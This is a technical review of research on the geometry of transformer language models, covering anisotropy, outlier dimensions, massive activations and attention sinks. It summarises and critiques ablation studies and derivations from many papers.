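Godey and colleagues doubt that word frequencies fully explain anisotropy. They measured models that read characters or bytes and so have no long tail of rare words. All of these models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and the ones that also predict characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic than the rest. In three speech models, every layer had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Most of the vision transformers they tested were anisotropic in some layers, whereas most convolutional vision networks, which do not use self-attention, were not.

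Godey and colleagues suspect that attention itself makes the activation vectors of unrelated tokens similar. How much one token attends to another depends on the dot product of a query and a key, two vectors computed from the residual stream. Attention focuses sharply on a few tokens only when some of these dot products are much larger than others. Godey and colleagues took an untrained transformer block and added the same vector to all its inputs. Larger vectors made attention sharper, although small ones had little effect. They then followed one BERT model through training. As attention became sharper, the average query and the average key in each attention head drifted along a common line, in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones.

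This shows that drift and sharp attention develop together, but not that the need for sharp attention causes the stream to drift. In BERT the average query is $W_Q \bar{x} + b_Q$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average input and $b_Q$ is a learned constant. Training could move the average query by changing $b_Q$ or $W_Q$ without changing $\bar{x}$.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether anisotropy always comes from a shared drift by checking if layers with a longer mean vector had a higher average cosine similarity. They found no significant relationship in GPT-2, some speech models and some character models. An earlier version of the work, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), interprets the vision results in the opposite way, attributing anisotropy to drift in the convolutional networks but not in the transformers. The test can't settle the question, because cosine similarity depends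 on the length of the mean relative to the individual vectors, whose lengths also change between layers. A high average cosine similarity over many random pairs always implies a shared direction.

Self-attention is not necessary for anisotropy, since Ethayarajh found anisotropy in ELMo, a recurrent network. It is also not sufficient, at least in every layer. XLNet is a transformer, but its average cosine similarity was about 0.05 or lower up to layer 3 in Timkey and van Schijndel's data, and one of the vision transformers that Godey and colleagues tested was isotropic throughout.

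The large Pythia models are the most direct counterexample among language models. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that their embedding spaces are isotropic and that their final LayerNorm is optimized for isotropy. Machina and Mercer also followed models through training and found that anisotropy did not develop as earlier theories predicted. Pythia models use self-attention and learn to predict words with very unequal frequencies, so those two factors together do not make anisotropy inevitable.

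This result need not conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding, also in Pythia models, that most of the middle-layer variance lies along one direction. A few very long vectors can put most of the variance in one direction without raising the average cosine similarity.

### Where unequal variance could come from

Centring doesn't change the variance, so the uneven spread of variance across directions needs a separate explanation. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* proposes one based on word frequency and the geometry of training. The paper assumes that activations near a token lie close to a curved surface. A small step along this surface stays mostly within the tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the surface at the starting point. If the step is a tenth of the surface's radius of curvature, the part outside the plane is about a twentieth as long as the step. The gradient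 of a layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input, so training adjusts the weights mainly along the tangent directions. Later activations then depend more on those directions, which strengthens the gradients along them.

Token frequency matters because the effect is strongest for small steps. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position across training checkpoints, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. The distance measures how far an embedding moves during training, which the paper uses as a proxy for how widely a token's vectors spread.

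The paper tests the gradient part of the theory in ten models. In each, it estimates the tangent directions from the main principal components of early activations and compares the gradients along them with those along an equal number of perpendicular directions. The gradients were usually much stronger along the principal components, often by a factor of ten or more per dimension, and the difference was greatest early in training.

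The experiment confirms that high-variance directions receive larger updates, but it doesn't establish that those updates created the variance. The gradient is a sum of error signals multiplied by centred activations, so it would tend to be larger along those directions even if the error signals were random. Because the calculation uses centred activations, it also doesn't explain where a shared mean comes from.

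Ordinary training settings also affect the spread. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that larger batches consistently led to high effective rank, while lower weight decay, which shrinks the weights less during training, substantially reduced it. Neither change had a consistent effect on performance.

### Clusters

Activations may also spread unevenly because they form groups. Suppose half of the tokens lie close to (10, 5) and the other half to (10, −5). Subtracting the overall mean of (10, 0) moves the groups to (0, 5) and (0, −5). The average cosine similarity drops from about 0.8 to about zero, but nearly all the variance still lies along the second coordinate. If we instead subtract each group's mean, only the scatter within the groups remains, which can be equal in every direction.

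Cai et al. (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, report that the activations of models such as BERT contain isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces. They find isotropy within the clusters even though the space as a whole is strongly anisotropic. Researchers disagree about whether GPT-2 has the same structure. In models that do, subtracting each cluster's mean removes both the shared direction and the variance between clusters. A global measure includes both, so it can give a very low dimensionality even when the activations within each cluster vary along many dimensions.

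Training a model to predict the next token may encourage its vectors to cluster. A language model picks the next token by comparing its final vector with one output vector per token, which makes it a linear classifier. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh point out that such a classifier does best when all inputs with the same label collapse to one point (*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, 2024). They trained word and sentence vectors directly on four classification tasks. On every task, the vectors became more clustered as their IsoScore fell, and the correlation between clustering and IsoScore ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

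Points in well-defined clusters can be isotropic, although Mickus and colleagues conclude that they can't. For example, four tight, equally large clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are perfectly separated, and the variance is the same in both directions, so the IsoScore is 1. Clustering conflicts with isotropy when there are few clusters compared with the number of dimensions. One of the four tasks sorts sentences into two classes, and if each class collapses to a point, all the variance lies along one line. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, usually far more than its width, so clustering by next token doesn't force the variance into a few directions. The variance could still concentrate in a few directions if some broad distinctions, such as punctuation versus words, separate the clusters much more widely than the rest.

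*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) takes the isotropy within clusters as a sign that models can already use the full expressive capacity of their space. But this isotropy isn't enough to show this, because some of the variation within clusters could be noise.

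## What are outlier dimensions, and what do they do?

Outlier dimensions are a handful of coordinates that take extreme values on most tokens, whatever the text is about, which makes unrelated tokens look alike. Massive activations, by contrast, are extreme on only a few tokens, but one coordinate can show both. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) reports that in Qwen3-235B, the first token's values in coordinates 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000, and that coordinate 1423 is also unusually large on most other tokens.

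The two can also occur separately. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned parameters that absorb a head's unneeded attention. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in it, but it still has outlier dimensions. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed the attention formula in a small GPT-2 model so that a head could attend to nothing. The first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, but the outlier dimensions remained.

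### Early ablations

The first studies deleted these coordinates and measured the damage. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates where LayerNorm's learned gain and shift are both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381. Zeroing their gain and shift in every layer changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. Because BERT is post-norm, this also sets the two coordinates of the residual stream to zero after each layer.

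Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* and measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied larger models in *LLM.int8()* and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value reached 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions.

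| Study | Model | Coordinates removed | Measure | Intact | Outliers removed | Random ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base | 2 | Loss | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | RoBERTa | 2 | Loss | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | GPT-2 (770M) | 1 | Loss | 3.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Puccetti and colleagues | BERT-base | 2 | MNLI accuracy | 84.5% | 58.4% | 84.5% |
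| Dettmers and colleagues | Models up to 13B | Up to 7 | Perplexity | – | +600% to 1,000% | +0.1% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the last row amounts to a loss increase of about 1.9 to 2.4, similar to BERT-base's. Removing six coordinates raised GPT-2's perplexity more than 300-fold, even though GPT-2 looks robust in the table.

Dettmers and colleagues studied outlier dimensions because they wanted to run models with 8-bit integers. If the largest value in a vector is 60, the simplest scheme uses steps of 60/127 = 0.47, so anything smaller than 0.24 rounds to zero. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, but they all fell in six coordinates. Keeping those coordinates in 16 bits was enough to preserve the model's performance.

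The damage from removing the coordinates is a poor measure of how much information they carry. A coordinate that sits near 20 on every token carries almost no information about the token, but later layers were trained with the 20 in place, so setting it to zero shifts all their inputs. In experiments by Kovaleva and colleagues, removing both coordinates after training BERT on MNLI lowered accuracy by 27.9 points, while removing them before that training lowered it by 1.4, so BERT could adapt to the loss. This is weak evidence, however, because even a BERT with random weights can learn such tasks fairly well.

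BERT's outlier dimensions vary slightly between tokens. Puccetti and colleagues found that their size correlates with how often the current token occurs in the training data. When they removed both outlier dimensions, attention heads that had concentrated on punctuation and on the markers at the start and end of a text stopped doing so. They found no such outliers in a protein model or an audio model, and suggest this could be because those models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 symbols.

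### Favoring common words

Macocco and colleagues give the clearest account of what some outlier dimensions do. They prompted eight models with 100 words from each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and studied the last layer's activations as each model predicted the next token. They called an activation extreme if its absolute value was in the top 1% for that layer, and defined an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose median value is extreme.

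They then set either the outlier dimensions or all the others to zero. Accuracy is given as a percentage, and the last two columns give the number of different tokens the model predicted across all passages.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Without outliers | Outliers only | Tokens, intact | Tokens, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 of 5,120 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
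| Mistral-7B | 28 of 4,096 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 of 4,096 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 of 5,120 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 of 5,120 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 of 5,120 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 of 3,584 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 of 5,120 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

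In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 points and made the predictions more varied. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. With only the outliers left, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens, and "the" made up 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions. Guessing common words is a sensible default, since "the" and "a" together are correct 7.5% of the time.

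The arithmetic of the final step explains how a few coordinates can do this. The score of token *t* is the dot product of the last vector *x* with the token's row $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix, and we can split it into the set *O* of outlier dimensions and the rest:

$$\text{score}_t = \sum_{i \in O} u_{t,i}\, x_i + \sum_{i \notin O} u_{t,i}\, x_i$$

If the outlier values hardly change between contexts, their contribution to a given token's score is nearly constant, and training can make it high for common tokens. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the scores of the tokens they favor as the other 5,084 dimensions combined.

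Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions don't change their values when a common word would be wrong. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", its outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the score of "the", as they do when it predicts "the". On its own, a lead of 5 would make one token about 150 times as likely as another. The model still predicts "States" because the other dimensions add even more to its score.

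This specialization develops gradually during training. At step 500, Pythia-12B had one outlier dimension and already overused "the", "and" and "of". The number of outlier dimensions rose from 7 at step 2,000 to 38 at step 4,000, when removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The drop grew to 3.3 points at step 16,000, 5.4 at step 64,000 and 8.7 by the end. The model therefore favored common words before this preference came to depend on the outlier dimensions.

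The other three models don't fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions nearly cancel, and removing them does little. Removing them from StableLM-2-12B lowers its accuracy but makes its predictions less varied. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT also does the opposite of the first five models, predicting common tokens more often without its outliers. But they removed coordinates throughout the network, and a model damaged that badly may predict common words for other reasons. Most of the last-layer outliers in the 2025 study are not outliers in earlier layers, so the frequency account explains little about those layers.

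### A volume control

In the earlier layers, outlier dimensions may matter mainly through normalization. Qiu and colleagues propose that they control the scale of the other coordinates. For example, if a stream of width 4,096 has one outlier and the other coordinates have a typical size of 1, RMSNorm shrinks those coordinates to 0.54 when the outlier is 100 and to 0.30 when it is 200.

The learned gain can remove most of the outlier from the result. In the models that Qiu and colleagues examined, the gain is close to 1 for most coordinates but as low as 0.004 to 0.006 for the outlier. With a gain of 0.006, the outlier in the example comes out as 0.32 when its value is 100 and as 0.37 when it is 200. The outlier therefore changes the size of the other coordinates but adds almost nothing to the result. In the last layer of Pythia-12B, by contrast, unusually large gains and shifts often coincide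 with the outlier dimensions and help make them extreme.

We would expect a tiny gain if the outlier serves to rescale the other dimensions, but training could also produce one by damping a useless outlier. Qiu and colleagues don't explain why a network would need this rescaling.

### Why single coordinates?

Neither function requires the large value to lie on a single coordinate. The blocks read from and write to the stream through matrices, so one can rotate the stream by any rotation matrix *R* and adjust the weights to match. Each matrix that writes becomes $R\,W_{\text{out}}$, and each matrix that reads becomes $W_{\text{in}} R^\top$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity,

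$$(W_{\text{in}} R^\top)(R x) = W_{\text{in}}\, x$$

and every block receives the same input as before. If training ignored the coordinate axes, a large value would usually lie along some diagonal direction. In a stream of width 1,280, a value of 100 in a random direction adds only about $100/\sqrt{1280}$ = 2.8 to each coordinate.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated what breaks this symmetry. They worked at Anthropic with a model of 200 million parameters and measured the kurtosis of each token's vector:

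$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2\right)^2}$$

A vector built from random directions has coordinates that look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. Setting one of 1,280 such coordinates to 20 standard deviations from the mean raises the kurtosis to about 74. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

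LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of outlier dimensions because its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each dimension depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, which makes the network fully symmetric under rotation. The model performed just as well, and the kurtosis of its activations was at least as high. Kaul and colleagues later found the same with a similar normalization.

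Numerical precision seems an unlikely cause of outlier dimensions. Computers lose small numbers when they add them to large ones, so keeping large values in separate coordinates might help. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model's weights, its loss changed by less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds.

They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In one model, all blocks shared the same rotation. The stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3, but the outliers reappeared when the activations were rotated into the blocks' coordinates. In another model, each block had its own rotation, and only slight traces of outliers remained. Both models performed as well as the original. The outliers therefore follow the coordinates the weights are stored in, and they grow large only when many layers share those coordinates.

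This suggested that the cause was Adam, which scales the update of each weight separately. Its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, *η*, in the direction that reduces the loss. If the gradient for two weights is (5, 0), the step has length *η*. In axes rotated by 45°, the same gradient is about (3.5, 3.5), so both weights move by *η* and the step has length of about 1.4*η*. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in either set of axes. Elhage and colleagues concluded only provisionally that Adam was the cause, because they had got there by ruling out other explanations.

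In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus tested the optimizer's effect directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. Its kurtosis ended more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam, but stayed at about the Gaussian value with gradient descent. Kaul and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 models and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also scales each weight's update separately, and about 3 with gradient descent. Their gradient-descent model predicted text worst, so it may have lacked outliers only because it had learned too little. That explanation doesn't fit Caples and Neuhaus's result, because they ran gradient descent for about 16 times as many steps as Adam, until it matched Adam's loss.

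*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) generalizes this distinction between optimizers for a simple model that is a product of two matrices. Gradient descent and the newer optimizers Muon and Shampoo treat all rotations of the model alike, whereas Adam and RMSProp do not.

Training with Adam explains why the outliers lie on coordinate axes, but not what the model uses them for. A model trained with gradient descent instead could still favor common words through one large, nearly constant direction spread over all the coordinates, with a kurtosis of 3. Large outliers also aren't inevitable with Adam. When Qiu and colleagues added a gate that could rescale the activations directly, their Adam-trained models had much smaller outliers.

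### The same coordinates in every layer

Measurements of the weights confirm that layers share their outlier coordinates. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) examined the attention matrices of 11 models. They measured the size of the weights that read from or write to each coordinate of the stream, and flagged the coordinates where this size was more than four standard deviations above the average.

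In BERT-base, coordinate 381 stands out in the key matrices of 8 of the 12 layers, and coordinate 308 in the output matrices of 8. The 2021 ablations removed these two coordinates. RoBERTa's coordinate 588, which Puccetti and colleagues had also identified, stands out in the output matrices of all 12 layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 1512 stands out in all 32 output matrices and coordinate 2533 in all 32 query matrices. Coordinate 2533 is also one of the two that hold the model's massive activations, so large weights alone aren't enough to identify which kind of outlier a coordinate carries. They may not indicate its influence either, because a tiny gain in the normalization layer can cancel large weights in the matrix that follows.

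Ordinary coordinates also have a slight tendency to carry individual meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, using their responses to 627 sentences. On sentences held out from the matching, the average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model's activations. The difference is small, but the original coordinates matched better in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation chosen to maximize the match did much better than the original coordinates, so most of the shared structure lies along other directions. In Pythia models, the gap between original and randomly rotated coordinates grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, and the researchers suggest the Adam optimizer as a possible cause.

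### How many dimensions do outliers use up?

If a coordinate served only as an outlier, features would have one fewer dimension to use. The largest count in the 2025 study is 38 of 5,120 coordinates, or 0.7% of the width. Losing all 38 would raise the typical overlap between two random directions from 0.01398 to 0.01403. Dewage and colleagues counted more broadly and found 54 coordinates in LLaMA-2-7B and 164 in LLaMA-3-8B that stand out in at least three layers. Those 164 are only 4% of the model's width, and nothing suggests that these coordinates can't also have other uses.

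The model could lose fewer usable dimensions than it has outlier dimensions. Several coordinates that stay constant form one fixed vector, which takes up a single direction. If three coordinates always hold (50, −30, 40), a feature can still use the direction (3, 5, 0), which is perpendicular to that vector. A feature can even use the fixed vector's direction, because a later block can learn to subtract the constant.

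There are practical limits to sharing an outlier dimension with other features. If the normalization layer multiplies a coordinate by 0.006, a later matrix needs weights about 170 times larger to read it as strongly as the others. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values near 50 are spaced 0.25 apart, so rounding erases weaker features added to the same coordinate.

When an outlier makes normalization divide the whole vector by a larger number, every coordinate shrinks, but this uses up no directions. A feature's signal and the interference from other features shrink by the same factor, and the angles between features stay the same. An outlier can make the model lose information in other dimensions when the arithmetic is too coarse for their smaller values. In the 8-bit scheme, for example, a single value of 60 causes small values in all the other coordinates to be rounded to zero.

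## How do massive activations form?

Massive activations form when a feed-forward block in an early layer amplifies one direction of its input so strongly that ordinary values grow to hundreds or thousands. Sun and colleagues, who named the phenomenon in 2024, count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. Some values in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000.

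These values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. To test whether they matter, Sun and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, whereas zeroing four values of ordinary size did no harm. Replacing the massive values with their averages left perplexity and accuracy almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases, constants that the model relies on but that carry no information about the particular text.

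### From an early layer to a late one

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed massive activations through the network. They number the attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, has 64 blocks. Block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, adds the massive activations to the residual stream. Block 62, in layer 31, cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 adds them and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

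The outputs of the blocks in between are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates, so the massive activations persist in the running sum.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces massive activations to a feed-forward block in one early layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and matches block 14. In that layer, the gain of the normalization before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token's vector much more than those of other tokens, and the feed-forward weights then amplify it further.

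Their removal tests suggest that "single layer" is too strong. Without that layer's feed-forward block, large values still appeared on the first token in the middle layers, although they faded later. Without the normalization before the block, the massive activations persisted but were much smaller. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found two blocks that write massive activations in Qwen2.5-7B, in layers 4 and 5, whereas Shi, Wang and colleagues list only layer 4.

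The accounts conflict more seriously over Llama 3.1. Shi, Wang and colleagues place the origin in layer 6 of the 8B base model and layer 7 of its instruction-tuned version. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places it in layer 2 of a DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Further training seems unlikely to move the origin by four layers, so the difference may come from how each group identifies the layer. Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward output above 100, while Shi, Wang and colleagues look for the sharpest growth from one layer to the next.

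Shi, Wang and colleagues also report that massive activations reappear in the last two layers, but don't explain why. These could be the values that cancel the earlier massive activations, since the blocks that do the cancelling in Qwen3-8B are in those same two layers.

### A quadratic amplifier

The feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen models multiply two readings of the same input. For each neuron *i*, the block takes the dot product of the normalized input *h* with two weight vectors, $g_i$ (the gate) and $u_i$. It passes the first result through a function called SiLU, multiplies it by the second, and adds the product to each output coordinate *k* with weight $w_{k,i}$:

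$$y_k = \sum_i w_{k,i}\;\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and nearly erases large negative ones. For example, it turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the gate's output is close to its input for tokens that develop massive activations. Treating the two as equal removes SiLU from the formula and leaves a quadratic function of the input:

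$$y_k \approx h^\top U_k h = h^\top S_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{k,i}\, g_i u_i^\top, \qquad S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(U_k + U_k^\top\right)$$

Each output coordinate has its own matrix $S_k$, whose eigenvalues show how strongly the block amplifies different input directions. For most coordinates, no eigenvalue stands out. For the coordinates that hold massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If *s* is the corresponding eigenvector, with length 1, then

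$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d_{\text{model}} \cos^2(s, h)$$

The last step works because RMSNorm gives every input a length of $\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$, once the learned gain is absorbed into the weights that follow. (The paper omits the square and prints $\lambda_k \sqrt{d_{\text{model}}} \cos(s, h)$.) For an input in a random direction, the squared cosine averages $1/d_{\text{model}}$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. An input that points exactly along *s* produces an output $d_{\text{model}}$ times as large, which is 4,096 times in Llama 2 7B.

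The matrices for all the massive coordinates have nearly the same main eigenvector, so an input aligned with it triggers all these coordinates together. Their values keep nearly fixed ratios, set by the eigenvalues. The four values from LLaMA2-7B, at two coordinates and two tokens, fit this pattern, with ratios of 1.69 (2,622/1,547) and 1.68 (802/477).

The weights show where the shared direction comes from. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a few neurons with very large output weights into the massive coordinates, whose vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ are almost parallel. If one such neuron dominates, then

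$$S_k \approx w_{k,i}\,\|g_i\|\,\|u_i\|\; s s^\top$$

Only the output weight $w_{k,i}$ differs between coordinates. The direction *s* depends on the neuron's input weights, so it is the same for every coordinate.

Two other groups identified such neurons. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) singled out neuron 7890 in Llama-2-7B because of its exceptionally large input weights. Most of its output weights are near zero, but a few are large, including the one into coordinate 2533, which holds massive activations. Mao and colleagues found neurons 7890 and 10411 by a different calculation.

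### One direction or one coordinate?

Mao and colleagues argue that a single input coordinate activates the amplifier, coordinate 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In their example, the first token's normalized vector had a value of 8.8 in that coordinate and absolute values below 2 in all others. The other tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1 in coordinate 894. If the output grows with the square of this value, 8.8 produces about 77 times as much output as 1.

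They tested coordinate 894 by feeding random vectors into the block. When they swapped a vector's largest value into that coordinate, the output contained massive activations. Swapping it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not produce them. They found a corresponding coordinate in each of six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, although in some models a large negative value triggers the block.

A single coordinate is compatible with an eigenvector *s* that lies mostly along one axis. The dispute is over how much SiLU changes the gate. Mao and colleagues compared the gate's values before and after SiLU across all neurons for first tokens. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama-2-7B, but only 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-2-7B was the only one of the six models that came reasonably close to 1.

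This undermines the derivation for other models more than the quadratic growth itself. The comparison includes thousands of neurons, but the approximation needs to hold only for the few that contribute most to the massive activations. Mao and colleagues derive quadratic growth without assuming that SiLU leaves every neuron unchanged. If the value *x* of one input coordinate becomes very large and positive, SiLU passes neurons whose gate weight for that coordinate is positive and shuts off those whose weight is negative. Both factors of each remaining neuron grow in proportion to *x*, so the output grows as $x^2$. In Llama-3.2-1B, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients in this limit.

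Massive activations can also form without such an amplifier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and varied the feed-forward design. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard design and 3,369 with an older design that lacks the multiplication. It still reached 688 when a linear layer replaced the feed-forward block and 637 when extra attention replaced it, but in these two models it grew gradually over many layers.

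### Why the first token?

Nearly any token can trigger the amplifier if it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so in later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

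The first token is special because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all of its attention goes to itself in every head. The attention block then reduces to a fixed linear map of the first token's normalized vector $\tilde{x}$:

$$\text{attention}(\tilde{x}) = \Big(\sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V\Big)\,\tilde{x}$$

Here, $W_V$ computes what a head passes on and $W_O$ writes it to the stream. Any later token receives a mixture that depends on the text before it. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the fixed map steers the first token towards *s*. Since a fixed map need not do this, training must have shaped it, and perhaps the embeddings, so that almost every first token ends up aligned with *s*.

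Li, Jiang and colleagues emphasize averaging instead. A later token receives an average of several tokens' information, and averaging reduces variance. For example, the average of ten independent vectors has a tenth of the variance of one. The first token keeps its full variance, and Li, Jiang and colleagues argue that this activates the neuron.

They tested this by blocking the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token, without changing what the other tokens could attend to. Later tokens then attended strongly to it, as they normally do to the first token, in both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In a second test, they left the attention pattern intact and enlarged the difference between that token's attention output and the average output. This had the same effect, but enlarging the whole output by the same factor did not.

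The blocking test supports both explanations, since a token that attends only to itself avoids averaging and also passes through the fixed linear map. High variance alone can't explain the vocabulary result, because if first tokens varied widely in random directions, only some would align with *s*. Nearly all do, so they must also share a component along it.

Yona and colleagues observed in 2025 that a word repeated many times can produce massive activations. Averaging helps explain this, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector, so its variance doesn't shrink.

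Periods and line breaks can behave like the first token because they attend mostly to themselves. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the embeddings of these tokens are nearly parallel to the vector of gains in the early normalization layers. Their largest coordinates therefore receive the largest gains, which makes their normalized vectors unusually long. In many attention heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself, so it goes through nearly the same linear map as a first token. This doesn't explain why only the first period or line break is affected in LLaMA2-7B, since later ones start from the same embedding.

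The 2024 paper suggests that these tokens are convenient places to store a constant, partly because every training text has a first token and all later positions can attend to it. Periods and line breaks carry little meaning, so overwriting their vectors loses little information. The constant appears only after a few layers, which may also let the model first copy the information those tokens do contain to other positions.

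### From massive activations to attention sinks

A token with massive activations usually becomes an attention sink, meaning it receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. The two are connected because normalization shrinks the token's other values to nearly zero when massive values are present. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, coordinate 2533 of the first token was still about 260 times the average size of the coordinates after normalization. Since the massive values have fixed ratios to one another, the normalized vector is almost the same for every text.

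The key of a token with massive activations is therefore nearly constant too, so a head can learn to produce queries that match it. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the attention scores for such tokens (the dot products of queries and keys) were slightly positive, while scores for other tokens were mostly negative. Attention weights depend on the exponentials of these scores, so a modest difference in scores can concentrate most of the attention on one token. If the first token scores 1 and twenty others score −4, the first receives 88% of the attention.

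Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. A sink token is a harmless default place to put that weight. Massive activations come to act as a bias because a head that attends to the sink adds nearly the same vector for almost any text.

Massive activations use up most of the capacity of a few tokens' vectors, because later blocks can extract little else from those vectors. At other tokens, the same coordinates have ordinary values and can still encode features.

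#### Weakening the signal

Mao and colleagues tested the link between massive activations and attention sinks by overwriting coordinate 894 of the first token just before the amplifying block in Llama-3.2-1B. When they set it to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer, averaged over heads and positions, fell from 89% to about 46%.

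However, the share stayed near 89% for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero. A large positive value in this coordinate is therefore enough to trigger massive activations in random vectors, but it isn't necessary for a sink in real text. Either other coordinates also drive the amplifier, or the sink can form without the full massive activation. The remaining 46% still seems substantial. In a ten-token sentence, for instance, evenly spread attention would give the first token 29%.

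Shi, Wang and colleagues intervened later, at the input to the attention blocks that follow the massive activations. They zeroed the first token's coordinates with the largest normalization gains, which weakened the attention sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, zeroing 10% of the coordinates raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%, and zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9%.

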